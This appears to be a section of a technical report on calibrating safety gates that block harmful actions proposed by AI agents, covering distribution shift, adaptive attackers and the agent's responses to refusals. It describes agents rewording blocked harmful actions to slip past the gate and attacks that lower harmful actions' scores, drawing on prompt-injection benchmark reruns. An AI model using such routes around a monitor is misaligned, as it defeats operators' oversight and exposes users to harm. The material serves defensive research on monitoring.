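The guarantees so far assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the log. In practice, that distribution can change when the company adds a tool, an app moves its buttons, the vendor replaces the model behind the agent, or attackers try something new. This section covers these outside changes. The gate's own decisions can also change what the agent proposes, which the next section covers.

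The operator's options depend on what has changed. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of harm given an input stays the same. The old labels are still correct, and the operator only has to give some of them more weight. If the chance of harm given an input changes too, the old labels no longer describe the new cases, and reweighting cannot correct for that.

| Change | Only the inputs shift if | The chance of harm also shifts if |
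|---|---|---|
| Task mix | Users request more payments, each as risky as before | Payments go to riskier recipients, and the gate cannot see this |
| Tools | The agent calls the same tools in new proportions | A delete command that used to move files to a bin now erases them |
| Interface | An app's new layout resembles screens already in the log | A button at the same coordinates now confirms a transfer, and the gate sees only coordinates |
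| Agent model | A new model proposes familiar actions more or less often | A new model skips checks that made the same proposals safe, and the gate sees only the proposal |
| Attackers | Known attacks become more common | A harmful payment now looks exactly like a harmless one |

The right column applies more often when the gate's input leaves out something relevant. Suppose the input is only the score, and payments that score 0.3 are harmful more often than calendar lookups with the same score. If payments become more common, the chance of harm at that score rises, even though neither kind of task has become more dangerous. A richer input, such as the tool, its arguments and the history of the run, makes covariate shift a more plausible assumption, but it also makes the change in the mix harder to estimate.

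Even under covariate shift, reweighting the old labels cannot account for a completely new tool, because the log contains no calls to it.

### A change in the task mix

Suppose that at the chosen threshold, executed harm is 1% for routine tasks and 10% for payments. With 90% routine tasks and 10% payments, the overall rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%.

If payments grow to 40% of tasks, it becomes

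0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%.

Harm has more than doubled, although each kind of task is as safe as before. Harm would exceed a 5% limit once payments made up more than 44% of tasks.

The abstention limit may fail first. If the gate withholds 25% of routine actions and 50% of payments, abstention rises from 27.5% to 35% as payments grow from 10% to 40% of tasks, and it exceeds a 30% limit once payments pass 20% (own calculations).

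An operator can protect both limits against such changes by calibrating a separate threshold for each kind of task. If harm is at most 5% for routine tasks and at most 5% for payments, it is at most 5% for every mix of the two. The same is true of abstention. However, each threshold is then calibrated on a smaller sample. With 100 payments in the log, conformal risk control allows at most four executed harms among them (own calculation). This example has 10, so payments would require a stricter threshold.

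### A bound for any shift

A more general bound uses the total variation distance between the calibration distribution P and the deployment distribution Q. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event, and it is written TV(P, Q). In the example, it is 30%, because the share of payments rises from 10% to 40%. If the calibration cases and the new case are independent, conformal risk control satisfies

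E[L(λ̂)] ≤ α + TV(P, Q),

where L is the loss on the new case. The argument has three steps (own derivation):

1. Fix a threshold. Its loss is between 0 and 1, so its average under Q is at most its average under P plus TV(P, Q).
2. The chosen threshold λ̂ depends only on the calibration cases. Once these are known, λ̂ is fixed and step 1 applies to it.
3. Average over all possible calibration sets. The average loss under P is at most α, so the average under Q is at most α + TV(P, Q).

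Step 1 also extends learn-then-test. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rates under Q are within their limits plus TV(P, Q).

Angelopoulos and colleagues published a much looser bound, which adds the distance once for every calibration case. With 1,000 cases, a distance of 0.1% adds 100 percentage points. The bound also fails unless the cases are independent, an assumption missing from their statement of it. In the earlier example of one action copied 1,000 times, every case has the same distribution as the next action, so the distances are all zero, but average harm is about 50%.

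Even the tighter bound is usually pessimistic. For the change in the task mix, it allows harm to rise from 1.9% to 31.9%, because it must cover the case where all the added traffic is harmful and executed. If the operator knows that only the mix has changed and that harm is between 1% and 10% for every kind of task, the increase is at most 30% × (10% − 1%) = 2.7 percentage points (own derivation), which equals the increase in the example.

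An operator can use the bound to leave room for a small shift. Suppose the operator of the running log expects a distance of at most 2% and calibrates to 3% harm and 28% abstention instead of 5% and 30%. Conformal risk control then allows at most 29 executed harms and 279 withheld actions. λ2, the loosest threshold that meets the harm limit, withholds 290 actions. λ3 meets the abstention limit but has 30 executed harms. Allowing for a shift of only two points therefore leaves no threshold that meets both limits (own calculations).

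The operator also has to justify the 2% figure, which unlabelled data cannot do. If a classifier can distinguish old inputs from new ones with 65% accuracy on a balanced sample, the distance must be at least 2 × 65% − 100% = 30%. But if the classifier does no better than chance, the distance could still be large, because a better classifier might distinguish them. The shift may also be in the labels, which the classifier does not use.

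### Reweighting the log

Under covariate shift, the operator can correct for the new mix by giving each logged case a weight

w(x) = (probability of input x in deployment) / (probability of x in calibration).

In the example, payments rose from 10% to 40% of tasks, so each logged payment gets a weight of 0.4/0.1, or 4, and each routine task gets a weight of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67.

Weighted conformal risk control, as Angelopoulos and colleagues describe it, replaces the ordinary average with a weighted one. For a new case with input x, the operator takes the largest λ for which

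(w(X_1)L_1(λ) + … + w(X_n)L_n(λ) + w(x)) / (w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x)) ≤ α.

The imaginary harmful case now gets the same weight as the new case. If the weights are known and covariate shift is the only change, average harm in deployment is at most α.

Suppose a log contains 900 routine tasks and 100 payments, and at some threshold nine of the routine tasks and 10 of the payments result in executed harms. The weighted harms add up to 9 × 0.67 + 10 × 4 = 46, and the weights add up to 1,000. The left-hand side is 4.7% for a new routine task and (46 + 4)/(1,000 + 4) = 4.98% for a new payment. Both values are just under a 5% limit, so the threshold passes, but one more harmful payment in the log would make it fail (own calculations).

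In general, the weighted rule gives each new input its own threshold, with stricter thresholds for inputs that have become more common. An operator who wants a single threshold can use the largest weight for every new case. This can only make the threshold stricter, so the harm guarantee still holds.

Reweighting also reduces the amount of evidence in the log. A common measure of this evidence is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 500, so the log of 1,000 tasks provides about as much evidence as 500 tasks from the new mix (own calculation).

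High-probability control also becomes stricter under a shift. One simple method turns the old log into a smaller sample from the new distribution. If no weight is above W, the operator keeps each case with probability w(x)/W. In the example, W = 4, so the operator keeps all 100 payments and about 150 of the 900 routine tasks. These cases have the 60/40 mix, and the exact binomial test applies unchanged (own derivation). With 250 cases, a single test at δ = 10% allows at most seven executed harms, compared with 40 in the full log without a shift. The 10 harmful payments alone exceed that limit, so the threshold that passed the weighted average rule fails here (own calculations).

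The penalty is larger still for losses that both rise and fall with the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) bounds the average risk when the operator picks from a grid of thresholds. The main excess term in the bound is proportional to W. With 1,000 cases and five thresholds, that term is about 4 percentage points without a shift and 17 with W = 4 (own calculation).

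### Where the weights come from

These methods treat the weights as known, but an operator usually has to estimate them. If there are only a few kinds of task, counting how often each occurs is enough. For richer inputs, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from unlabelled deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability g of coming from deployment, the weight is proportional to g/(1 − g), and the constant of proportionality cancels out of the weighted rule. If the two samples are the same size, a payment in the example has g = 0.8, which gives the correct weight of 4.

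Errors in the weights cause errors in the estimated risk. Aldirawi and colleagues show that for a fixed threshold, the resulting bias is at most the average absolute error of the weights. They do not give a full guarantee for thresholds chosen with estimated weights, which they leave to future work.

Feng and colleagues propose a simple weighting scheme for CORA, their gate for phone agents. They weight each case by how much more often its app appears in recent unlabelled traffic than in the calibration data, and clip very small and very large weights for stability. They describe the scheme as a way to handle extreme shifts, and list richer weights for changes in apps, operating systems and languages as future work.

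App-level weights correct for a change in which apps people use, but not for a change in what they do within an app. If users of a banking app start making more transfers and checking their balance less, both actions still get the same weight.

Clipping makes the estimated harm rate less variable, but also makes it too low whenever the clipped cases are the dangerous ones. If the operator in the example clipped the payment weight at 2, the weighted harm rate would be 3.25%, although the true rate under the new mix is 4.6% (own calculation).

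### Different evidence for harm and abstention

The operator can still test the abstention rate directly on new traffic, because the gate scores every new proposal. The operator draws a random sample, counts how many actions each threshold would withhold, and applies the exact binomial test to those counts. This requires no weights, labels or assumption about the kind of shift, and it also covers calls to new tools, since the gate scores those too.

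This helps when allowing for a shift rules out every threshold, as it did on the running log. The operator can still calibrate harm to 3%, which leaves thresholds λ1 and λ2, but can measure abstention on new traffic instead of allowing for a shift. If λ2 withheld 29.0% of 10,000 new proposals, it would pass the 30% limit, as in the section on dependence.

The operator cannot certify harm from unlabelled traffic in the same way. Suppose two deployments have identical proposals and scores, but in one of them the payment provider has stopped checking recipients' names and rejecting fraudulent transfers. Their harm rates differ, but no test on the proposals can tell them apart. The operator needs either labels from the new traffic or a good reason to believe that the chance of harm given an input has not changed.

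Fresh labels are the more reliable option, and a modest number can be enough to test one threshold. With 200 newly labelled tasks, a threshold passes a 5% harm limit at δ = 10% if at most five tasks end in executed harm (own calculation). For this limit, the operator only has to label the actions the threshold would execute, since a withheld action has a loss of 0. A failure limit needs new labels too.

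### The cost of certifying both limits after a shift

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies how much labelled and unlabelled data an operator needs. Its procedure assumes covariate shift and uses n labelled cases from the old distribution and m unlabelled cases from the new one. It either certifies a threshold that limits selective harm to α and lets the gate execute at least a share β of the new traffic, or refuses to certify one.

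Let β* be the largest share of new traffic that any rule could execute while keeping selective harm within α. The slack s = β* − β is the distance between what is possible and what the operator demands. Liu and colleagues find that the smallest slack a procedure can certify is roughly

s ≈ (1/κ)√(β/n) + √(β/m) + ρ/κ.

Here κ measures how quickly harm grows near the maximum. A gate that executes the safest actions first eventually has to accept actions whose chance of harm is above α, and offsets them with the safer ones. κ is how far above α these last actions are. By stopping at β, s short of the maximum, the gate avoids them and keeps a reserve of at least κs below its harm limit. Each term of the formula comes from something that could hide the available room:

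- (1/κ)√(β/n) comes from random error in the harm estimate, which has to be smaller than the reserve κs. More labelled cases reduce it.
- √(β/m) comes from random error in the share executed, which has to be smaller than s. More unlabelled cases from the new traffic reduce it.
- ρ/κ comes from error in the estimated weights, where ρ is the size of that error among the executed cases. It is zero if the weights are known.

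Labelled data is usually the limiting factor. With a 60% floor, a slack of five percentage points and κ = 10 points, the formula gives about 24,000 labelled cases but only 240 unlabelled ones, ignoring constants and logarithms (own calculation). Halving the slack would quadruple both numbers.

The formula combines several theorems. Liu and colleagues prove that their procedure reaches the first two terms when the weights are known. They also prove that no valid procedure can do substantially better when the weights are unknown, but only for harm limits between 20% and 90% and floors of up to 60%. The running log's 5% limit and 70% floor are outside these ranges, so the formula's lower bound is unproven for those settings.

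When the weights are completely unknown, collecting more data may not be enough. Suppose the operator knows only that no input has become more than twice as common. Liu and colleagues prove that for α = β = 50% and any sample size, there is some deployment in which the gate could safely execute 75% of the traffic but every valid procedure refuses at least half the time. Intuitively, inputs can be so varied that no two are alike, so the samples don't show whether the shift has made the harmful inputs or the harmless ones more common.

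To escape this result, the operator has to assume some structure. Liu and colleagues divide the inputs into K groups fixed in advance and assume that all inputs in a group have the same weight, as with routine tasks and payments. Their procedure then works as follows:

1. Split the old labelled cases and the new unlabelled cases into two parts each.
2. Use one part of each to estimate the weight of every group.
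3. On the remaining labelled cases, compute an upper bound on the weighted average of Z = E × (L − α), where E is 1 if the gate executes the action and L is the harm. This is the quantity from the section on selective harm. The bound has to be below zero by a margin that covers errors in the weights.
4. On the remaining unlabelled cases, compute a lower bound on the share executed, which has to be at least β.
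5. Among the thresholds that pass both tests, choose the one with the highest lower bound on the share executed, or refuse if there are none.

A refusal includes the name of the failed test. If no threshold passes the automation test, the operator may need more unlabelled traffic. If some thresholds pass that test but none of them also passes the harm test, more labels may help, unless the limits are impossible to meet.

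Liu and colleagues note that earlier work controlled harm under covariate shift with high probability. They credit Zecchin and colleagues (2025) with methods for ordinary averages, such as the executed-harm rate, and Almeida and colleagues (2025) with a theorem that covers rates among selected cases, such as selective harm. Neither also certifies a minimum share of actions executed, and Almeida and colleagues' theorem assumes the estimated weights are accurate.

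### How often the procedure certifies anything

Liu and colleagues tested the procedure on 1,024 simulated settings with four strengths of shift, mostly with 1,000 repetitions each and δ = 5%. They compared it with a version that knows the true weights and with four other methods. The last column gives the number of settings in which the rate of false certificates was significantly above δ, after a correction for multiple testing.

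| Method | Settings certified | Settings with too many false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Known weights | 583 | 0 |
| Estimated weights | 8 | 0 |
| Harm limit without an automation floor | 112 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Plug-in estimates | 1,024 | 662 |
| Worst case over a range of shifts | 0 | 0 |

Neither version of the procedure issued a false certificate. The methods in the third, fourth and fifth rows failed often, but none of them is guaranteed to meet both limits under a shift. Their results show that using them for this purpose is dangerous, not that their guarantees are flawed.

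The low count for estimated weights is a serious practical limitation. In one setting, the version with known weights certified a threshold in every repetition with 16,384 cases, while the version with estimated weights needed 1,048,576, or 64 times as many. The two versions also differ in other details, so estimating the weights explains only part of this gap. The gap widened with more groups. With about a million cases, the version with estimated weights always certified a threshold with four groups, 72% of the time with eight, and never with 16 or more.

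Avoiding false certificates also depends on correct grouping. In a separate simulation, Liu and colleagues made the weights vary within groups, so that the more harmful inputs in a group became more common. The procedure cannot detect this change and issued false certificates. The version with the true weights remained valid. An operator who groups tasks by tool would face the same problem if large payments became more common relative to small ones.

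The simulations suggest that the overall effective sample size can be a poor guide to how much data is needed. In one family of simulated deployments, its correlation with the number of cases required was 0.03, compared with 0.94 for a similar measure restricted to the executed cases. This is because a large weight adds no noise to the harm estimate if the gate withholds the action. The evidence from a second family was less clear.

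In a test on real data, Liu and colleagues calibrated a question-answering system on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and deployed it on NewsQA, whose questions are about news stories. They required the system to answer at least 60% of questions, with at most 10% of those answers wrong. The procedure refused in all 1,000 repetitions for each of two language models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

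Refusing was apparently correct. Using the NewsQA labels afterwards, the researchers estimated that Llama could answer only 5.0% of questions within the 10% error limit, and DeepSeek 20.9%. Even with a 20% limit, DeepSeek's estimate was 52.5%, below the floor. More data would therefore not have helped. The plug-in method accepted Llama in 99.9% of repetitions, with a true error rate of 27.8%. However, the procedure that refused certifies only eight of 1,024 simulated settings, so it would probably have refused an easier task too. Its refusal here is therefore weak evidence that it can distinguish impossible tasks from feasible ones.

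### Weighting by similarity in ToolChain-CRC

Opoku and Banahene, who treat each complete agent run as one case, use a different kind of weight. ToolChain-CRC describes each run by numerical features of its request, retrieved documents, tool calls and answer. Logged runs that resemble the current one get more weight. The method then requires the share of all runs that are both accepted and contain a failure, calculated with these weights, to be below the limit by a margin,

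√(ln(m/δ) / (2 n_eff)),

where m is the number of candidate thresholds and n_eff is the effective sample size. With few similar runs, n_eff is small and the margin is large.

The guarantee assumes that runs with similar features have similar risks. More precisely, it assumes that the average loss on current traffic differs from the average loss on the weighted log by at most a constant C times the Wasserstein distance between their feature distributions. This distance measures how far the features have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Under this assumption, the current risk is at most α + C × distance with probability at least 1 − δ. A new kind of failure that the features do not capture would break the assumption.

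The weights also depend on the final answer, so they can't be computed until the run ends. This is acceptable for an agent that answers questions, but an agent that makes payments may have already sent one by then.

Opoku and Banahene tested the method on streams of tasks that became harder halfway through, with worse retrieval and, in most cases, less reliable tools. The limit was 8%. The table gives the share of all runs after the change that the gate accepted and that contained a failure:

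| Experiment | Score for the final answer only | Score for the whole run, fixed threshold | ToolChain-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Simulated retrieval and tool use | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Retrieval from SQuAD | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Question-answering pipeline | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Agent loop with retrieval and tools | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

In the first four experiments, scoring the whole run was enough to stay within the limit, and the weights added little. The weights may have mattered in the agent loop, where the fixed threshold let through almost three times the permitted 8%. But ToolChain-CRC also applies a stricter margin, and Opoku and Banahene do not separate its effect from that of the weights there. The agent loop retrieves real text and uses deterministic tools, but it does not call a commercial language model.

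In the agent loop, too, a harm limit is little guide to the failure rate. ToolChain-CRC accepted only 13.6% of the harder tasks, and about 40% of those contained a failure. It completed about 8% of all tasks without a failure, the same share as the final-answer method, which accepted 43.6%. The stricter gate therefore removed many bad runs with almost no net loss of good ones. But retrieval failed on 91.4% of the tasks, so no threshold could have brought the overall failure rate, counting rejected tasks as failures, below that figure (own calculations).

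Opoku and Banahene also checked how useful their drift guarantee was. They estimated C from earlier data by comparing how much failure rates changed as the features changed across groups of 60 runs. They then multiplied C by the measured drift and added the sampling margin, for a typical total of 67.5 percentage points after the shift. Even with no failures in the weighted log, the theorem would guarantee only that accepted failures were at most 67.5%, far above the 8% limit.

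The observed rate of accepted failures was 0.3% of all runs, mainly because the gate intervened on 97.7% of runs. A gate that accepts only 2.3% of runs cannot have an accepted-failure rate above 2.3%, however poor its score is. About one in eight accepted runs contained a failure (own calculation).

The 67.5 points are not even a reliable upper limit on the effect of drift. Opoku and Banahene measure drift as the distance between average features, which can be much smaller than the Wasserstein distance. If half the runs become longer and half become shorter, the average length may not change. They also estimate C as the 90th percentile of the observed slopes, so a tenth of the slopes were steeper. They recommend treating the total as a warning and collecting new calibration runs when it is large, which seems better than treating it as a guarantee.

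### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can shift the distribution in two ways, by attacking more often and by attacking better. More frequent attacks are easier to handle. On the running log, 20% of proposals are harmful, and the agent executes 15% of those at λ3. If the harmful share doubled to 40% and the scores within each group stayed the same, executed harm at λ3 would rise from 3.0% to 6.0% and abstention from 26.2% to about 41%. Even at λ5, abstention would be about 34%, so no threshold on the grid would meet the 30% limit (own calculations).

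Most of the added abstentions are attacks that the gate correctly blocks. Limits on the miss rate and the false-block rate avoid this problem because neither rate depends on how common attacks are.

Better attacks change the scores of harmful proposals, and we can't tell from the old log by how much. One response is to calibrate for the worst attack within a stated range. Angelopoulos and colleagues replace each case's loss with its largest value under any permitted change to the input, then apply conformal risk control as usual. Average harm then stays within the limit for every attack in that range.

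For an action gate, if attackers can lower a harmful action's score by at most ε, the operator can calibrate normally and then subtract ε from the threshold (own derivation). Suppose the thresholds in the running log are evenly spaced. Conformal risk control gave λ4 for the 5% harm limit, so the operator would need λ3 if attackers can lower scores by one step and λ2 if they can lower them by two. Three steps would require λ1, which withholds 35% of actions and exceeds the abstention limit.

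An agent that takes many actions gives an attacker many chances. If the gate's miss rate is at most β on ordinary harmful proposals and an attack can raise it by at most r at any step, the union bound from the previous section gives

P(unsafe run) ≤ T × (β + r)

for a run of at most T steps (own derivation). With 20 steps and β = 0.25%, the bound is 5% without an attack. If attacks add one percentage point per step, it rises to 25%. Once r exceeds 0.25 points, even a gate with no ordinary misses cannot guarantee a 5% limit this way.

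r and ε cannot be estimated from calibration data, because both describe attacks that may not have happened yet. Testers who attack the gate can establish a lower bound on r, but a more skilled attacker may exceed it. Attacks tailored to a particular defence tend to succeed far more often than the fixed attacks in a benchmark.

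## When the gate changes the agent's behaviour

The shifts in the previous section come from outside the gate. A gate can also cause a shift, called gate-induced shift, because the agent sees each refusal and responds to it. After a gate withholds a payment, the agent may give up, propose the same payment in other words, or look for another way to pay. Its later proposals then depend on the threshold.

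Harm and failure at an approval threshold λ depend on how the agent behaves when it is gated at λ. An ungated log contains no refusals, so it cannot show what the agent does after one. This is not a problem if the gate ends the run at the first refusal, but many gates let the agent continue.

On the running log, the gate withholds 170 harmful and 92 harmless actions at λ3. Suppose the agent gets a second attempt at each task. If it rewords every blocked harmful action and the gate again misses 15% of them, executed harm rises from 3.0% to about 5.6%, over the 5% limit. If it instead replaces every blocked harmful action with a safe one that the gate executes, harm stays at 3.0% and the share of tasks that end in a refusal falls from 26.2% to 9.2%. The log is compatible with both outcomes, and without an assumption about how the agent responds, it only bounds harm at λ3 between 3.0% and 29.2%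 (own calculations).

A stricter threshold may also cause more harm, which cannot happen on a fixed log. For example, blocking a harmless lookup might push the agent towards a riskier tool. The guarantee of conformal risk control then no longer holds, because it requires that harm never increase as the threshold gets stricter. Learn-then-test remains valid, but only if each threshold is tested on data collected with that threshold in place.

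### Two systems that an ungated log cannot tell apart

Ray proves that the problem exists using two systems that each propose two actions. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so its error rates are identical in both systems. The first proposal is harmful with probability q. If it is executed, the second proposal is harmless in both systems, so their ungated runs are identical too.

The systems differ only after a refusal. In system A, the next proposal is always harmless. In system B, it is harmful with probability p. A gate that must never execute a harmful action has to withhold the first proposal in both. It can then execute the second in A, but has to withhold it in B because the score reveals nothing. The expected number of harmless proposals withheld is

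- 1 − q in system A,
- (1 − q) + (1 − p) in system B.

With q = 20% and p = 50%, these values are 0.8 and 1.3 per run. A gate that withholds the first proposal and executes the second would cause no harm in A but cause harm in half of all runs in B (own calculations).

Therefore, no method that uses only ungated runs and the judge's scores on fixed examples can find the best trade-off in both systems, however many runs it has. This result does not rule out methods that produce bounds, make assumptions about how the agent responds, or use data from gated runs.

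A second model from Ray shows how large the error can be. The first proposal gets a high score 40% of the time and is then harmful with probability 80%. Otherwise it gets a low score and is harmful with probability 20%. Executing this proposal ends the run, while withholding it leads to one more proposal, which always gets a low score. The second proposal is harmful with probability 60% if the first score was high and 2% if it was low.

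With a gate that withholds only high-scoring actions, harm would occur in 12% of runs if every refusal ended the run (own calculation). With the retry, harm occurs in 36% of runs, because a dangerous agent responds to a refusal with a proposal that looks safe.

To keep harm within 5%, a gate that chooses between fixed thresholds at random withholds an average of 1.14 harmless proposals per run. A gate that also bases its second decision on the first score withholds only 0.55. After blocking a high-scoring first proposal, this gate always withholds the second too. A risk score that takes the gate's earlier refusals into account may therefore be more useful than one calculated for each proposal in isolation.

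### Live reruns with and without a gate

Ray's AgentDojo reruns, cited in the first section for the drop in task success, let the agent respond to refusals. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The stricter gate used a 3-billion-parameter judge, and the lighter gate used a 7-billion-parameter judge with a higher threshold. Each of the last two columns gives the results without a gate, with the lighter gate and with the stricter gate, in that order.

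| Tasks | Episodes | Calls withheld (lighter / stricter) | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 32% / 91% | 8.3% / 6.9% / 0.0% | 38.2% / 39.6% / 37.5% |
| Slack | 105 | 35% / 60% | 23.8% / 10.5% / 2.9% | 21.9% / 12.4% / 16.2% |
| Travel | 140 | 0% / 62% | 5.7% / 6.4% / 0.7% | 10.7% / 9.3% / 6.4% |
| Workspace | 560 | 3% / 85% | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 26.4% / 26.4% / 16.3% |
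| All | 949 | 12% / 78% | 4.7% / 3.2% / 0.4% | 25.4% / 24.3% / 18.0% |

The stricter gate clearly reduced attacks, but the agent also completed roughly 70 fewer tasks. Of these, 57 were workspace tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without a gate (own calculation). The lighter gate had no significant effect across all tasks, though it did reduce attacks on Slack, where completed tasks also fell.

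Good results on fixed examples did not guarantee that a judge would work well as a live gate. Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge in Ray's static study, did not significantly reduce successful attacks at any of three thresholds on banking and Slack tasks. At its strictest banking setting, it withheld 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144. Other thresholds might have worked better.

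Ray then repeated the 389 banking, Slack and travel episodes and compared each episode's outcome with and without a gate. In the comparison for the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when there was no gate, and five succeeded only when there was one. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking one action can redirect the agent into a different attack.

Random variation between runs could also explain some of those cases. Two runs of the same 389 episodes without a gate produced 45 and then 38 successful attacks. On travel tasks, successful attacks rose from eight to nine even though the lighter gate withheld nothing. Repeating each condition several times would help separate the gate's effect from random variation. The two-system proof does not depend on these counts.

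### Fresh runs for each threshold

The most direct remedy is to run the agent under every candidate threshold. The operator uses a separate sample of independent tasks for each threshold and records whether each complete run did harm and whether it failed. The exact binomial tests remain valid, as does using the larger of the two p-values. This approach requires no assumptions about how the agent responds to refusals or whether harm rises with λ.

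Testing each threshold with a live gate takes many runs. Suppose a live gate has a true harm rate of 3.0% and a true failure rate of 37.9%, the observed rates at λ3. With 1,000 runs, it would pass a 5% harm limit about 97% of the time and a 42% failure limit about 91% of the time. Testing five thresholds this way takes 5,000 runs. Using separate samples barely loosens the correction for multiple testing, raising the cutoff for each threshold from 2% to 2.09% (own calculations).

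Fixed-sequence testing saves runs because the operator needs to test a threshold only if the previous one has passed. The betting test from the section on learn-then-test also lets the operator stop sampling early. Either way, the runs belong in a sandbox, because outside one a bad threshold does real harm while the operator is testing it.

Ray's 949 episodes combine 97 user tasks with 35 attack goals. Because episodes share tasks and attack goals, they would not count as 949 independent tasks. An operator who builds test runs by combining a few components has the same problem.

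One option is to run one threshold, recalibrate on its runs, switch to the new threshold and repeat, but each switch changes the agent's behaviour again. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, study this loop in simulated motion planning, where one vehicle's safety margin changes how the others move. They prove that repeated recalibration settles on a stable margin if each change in the margin causes a smaller change in the next one.

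The same condition would apply to a gate. If moving the threshold by 0.10 moves the next calibrated threshold by 0.05, successive changes shrink, but if it moves the next one by 0.12, they may keep growing (own example). Even a threshold that has settled needs a final test on new runs, because the operator used the earlier runs to choose it.

### Reusing the log up to the first refusal

A new gate has no effect on a run until its first refusal, as the section on runs explained, so running every task again wastes information. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, use this to predict the effect of changing a gate. They replay each logged run until the new gate would act differently, and sort the runs into three groups:

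- If the gate never intervenes, the logged outcome stands.
- If the gate stops the run, the operator keeps any harm that has already happened and counts the task as failed.
- If the gate refuses an action and lets the agent continue, the log cannot supply the rest. The operator restores a saved copy of the environment from just before the refusal and runs the agent from there.

At a fixed threshold, this gives one outcome per logged task. If the assumptions below hold, these outcomes have the same distribution as live runs, so the exact binomial test applies to them (own derivation). On the running log, testing λ3 would take 262 continuations instead of 1,000 new runs, and testing all five thresholds would take at most 1,347 instead of 5,000. A single test at δ = 10% allows 40 executed harms and λ3 already has 30, so λ3 would pass only if at most 10 of the 262 continuations ended in harm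 (own calculations).

The harm limit that can be certified depends on what the log records. In one test of a gate that stops the run, Zhao and colleagues could certify a limit of 6.4% when the log recorded harm at each step. When it recorded only whether the run did harm at some point, the limit rose to 15.9%, because the log did not show whether the harm came before or after the stop.

The operator also has to save a copy of the environment in advance at each step where the gate could first block. For a threshold gate, these are the steps whose score is higher than all the earlier scores. The five-step invoice run in the section on runs had scores of 0.10, 0.40, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, so a first block can happen only at steps 1, 2 and 4. Step 3 forwards the bank details, so any run that reaches step 4 has already done harm, and the operator needs the copy at step 4 only to measure failure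 (own example).

Zhao and colleagues tested two retry gates on a log of 7,200 runs by an agent that executes commands in a sandbox. Gate 1 first intervened in 14% of runs, and gate 2 in 41%. The harm rates were:

| Method | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Log plus continuations | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Bounds from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Treat each refusal as a stop | 24.5% | 10.0% |
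| Skip the blocked action and keep the rest of the log | 31.1% | 19.0% |
| Ignore the gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |

The continuations came within one percentage point of the live results and led to the same decisions. The rule was to approve a gate if 95% confidence bounds put harm at no more than 25% and task success at no less than 37%. Gate 2 passed and gate 1 did not. The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate. If each refusal had been treated as a stop, the harm estimate itself for gate 1 would have been just under the limit.

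The continuations used 15% of the agent calls that a full-scale live test of both gates would have needed. A smaller live test, with its size chosen afterwards to reach both decisions reliably, would have needed about twice as many calls as the continuations. Neither comparison includes the agent calls used to collect the original log.

The method relies on four assumptions:

- Apart from the gate, nothing changes: the model, tools, users and environment behave as they did in the log.
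- The agent does not know about the new gate before the gate acts.
- The declared result of a stop is correct. For example, no harm follows after the run ends.
- A restored run behaves like a live run from the same point.

The second assumption failed in one of the tests. When Zhao and colleagues mentioned the gate in the agent's prompt, the agent abandoned 181 of 400 tasks, more than the replay had predicted. An agent that keeps a memory of earlier refusals could violate the assumption in the same way.

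Small restoration errors matter less when few runs need a continuation. If restored runs differ from live ones by a total variation distance of at most γ, and the gate leaves a share m of runs unresolved, the estimated harm is off by at most m × γ. For gate 2, m was about 35% and live harm was 8.5 points below the limit, so no procedure could reliably approve the gate once γ reached about 24% (own calculation). Live harm slightly exceeded the prediction in all four experimental comparisons of retry gates. The checks on restored environments covered only files, so other parts of the state may have differed.

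### Reweighting runs from a safe system

Live testing and continuations both require new runs of the untested gate. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with data from a system already known to be safe. Its method uses policies, which assign a probability to each possible action in each context. For an action gate, the policy would describe the agent and the gate together.

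The method mixes a safe policy and a new one by limiting how much more often the mixture may take each action:

mixed probability ∝ min(new probability, β × safe probability).

As β increases, the mixture shifts from the safe policy to the new one. To estimate the harm of a mixture, the operator weights each logged case by its probability under the mixture divided by its probability under the safe policy. The operator tests values of β from the smallest upwards, adding one imaginary harmful case as in conformal risk control, and keeps the last value before the weighted harm exceeds the limit.

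Suppose a safe system executes a random 10% of payments and sends the rest to a reviewer, and a new system would execute 80%. At β = 2, the formula gives execution and review equal weight, so the mixture executes 50%. In a log of 1,000 payments, the safe system executed 100, and eight of those caused harm. Each executed payment gets a weight of 5, and the weighted test gives (8 × 5 + 5)/1,005 = 4.5%, which passes a 5% limit. At β = 3, the mixture executes 60% and the result is 5.4%, which fails. On a fine grid of β values, the largest β that passes is about 2.5 (own calculations).

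This works because changing the policy alters only how often the system takes each action. A payment that the new system executes is as risky as the same payment in the safe system. For losses between 0 and 1 and limits below 50%, Prinster and colleagues prove that average harm is at most

α + (1 − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one case in the data changes. With a 5% limit and ε = 2%, the bound is 6.9% (own calculation).

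The guarantee requires stable contexts, known action probabilities, exact weights and a reference policy whose harm is within the limit. The exact weights take too long to compute after several updates, so the experiments use approximations that the theorem does not cover. An operator who gets the agent through a vendor may not know the action probabilities.

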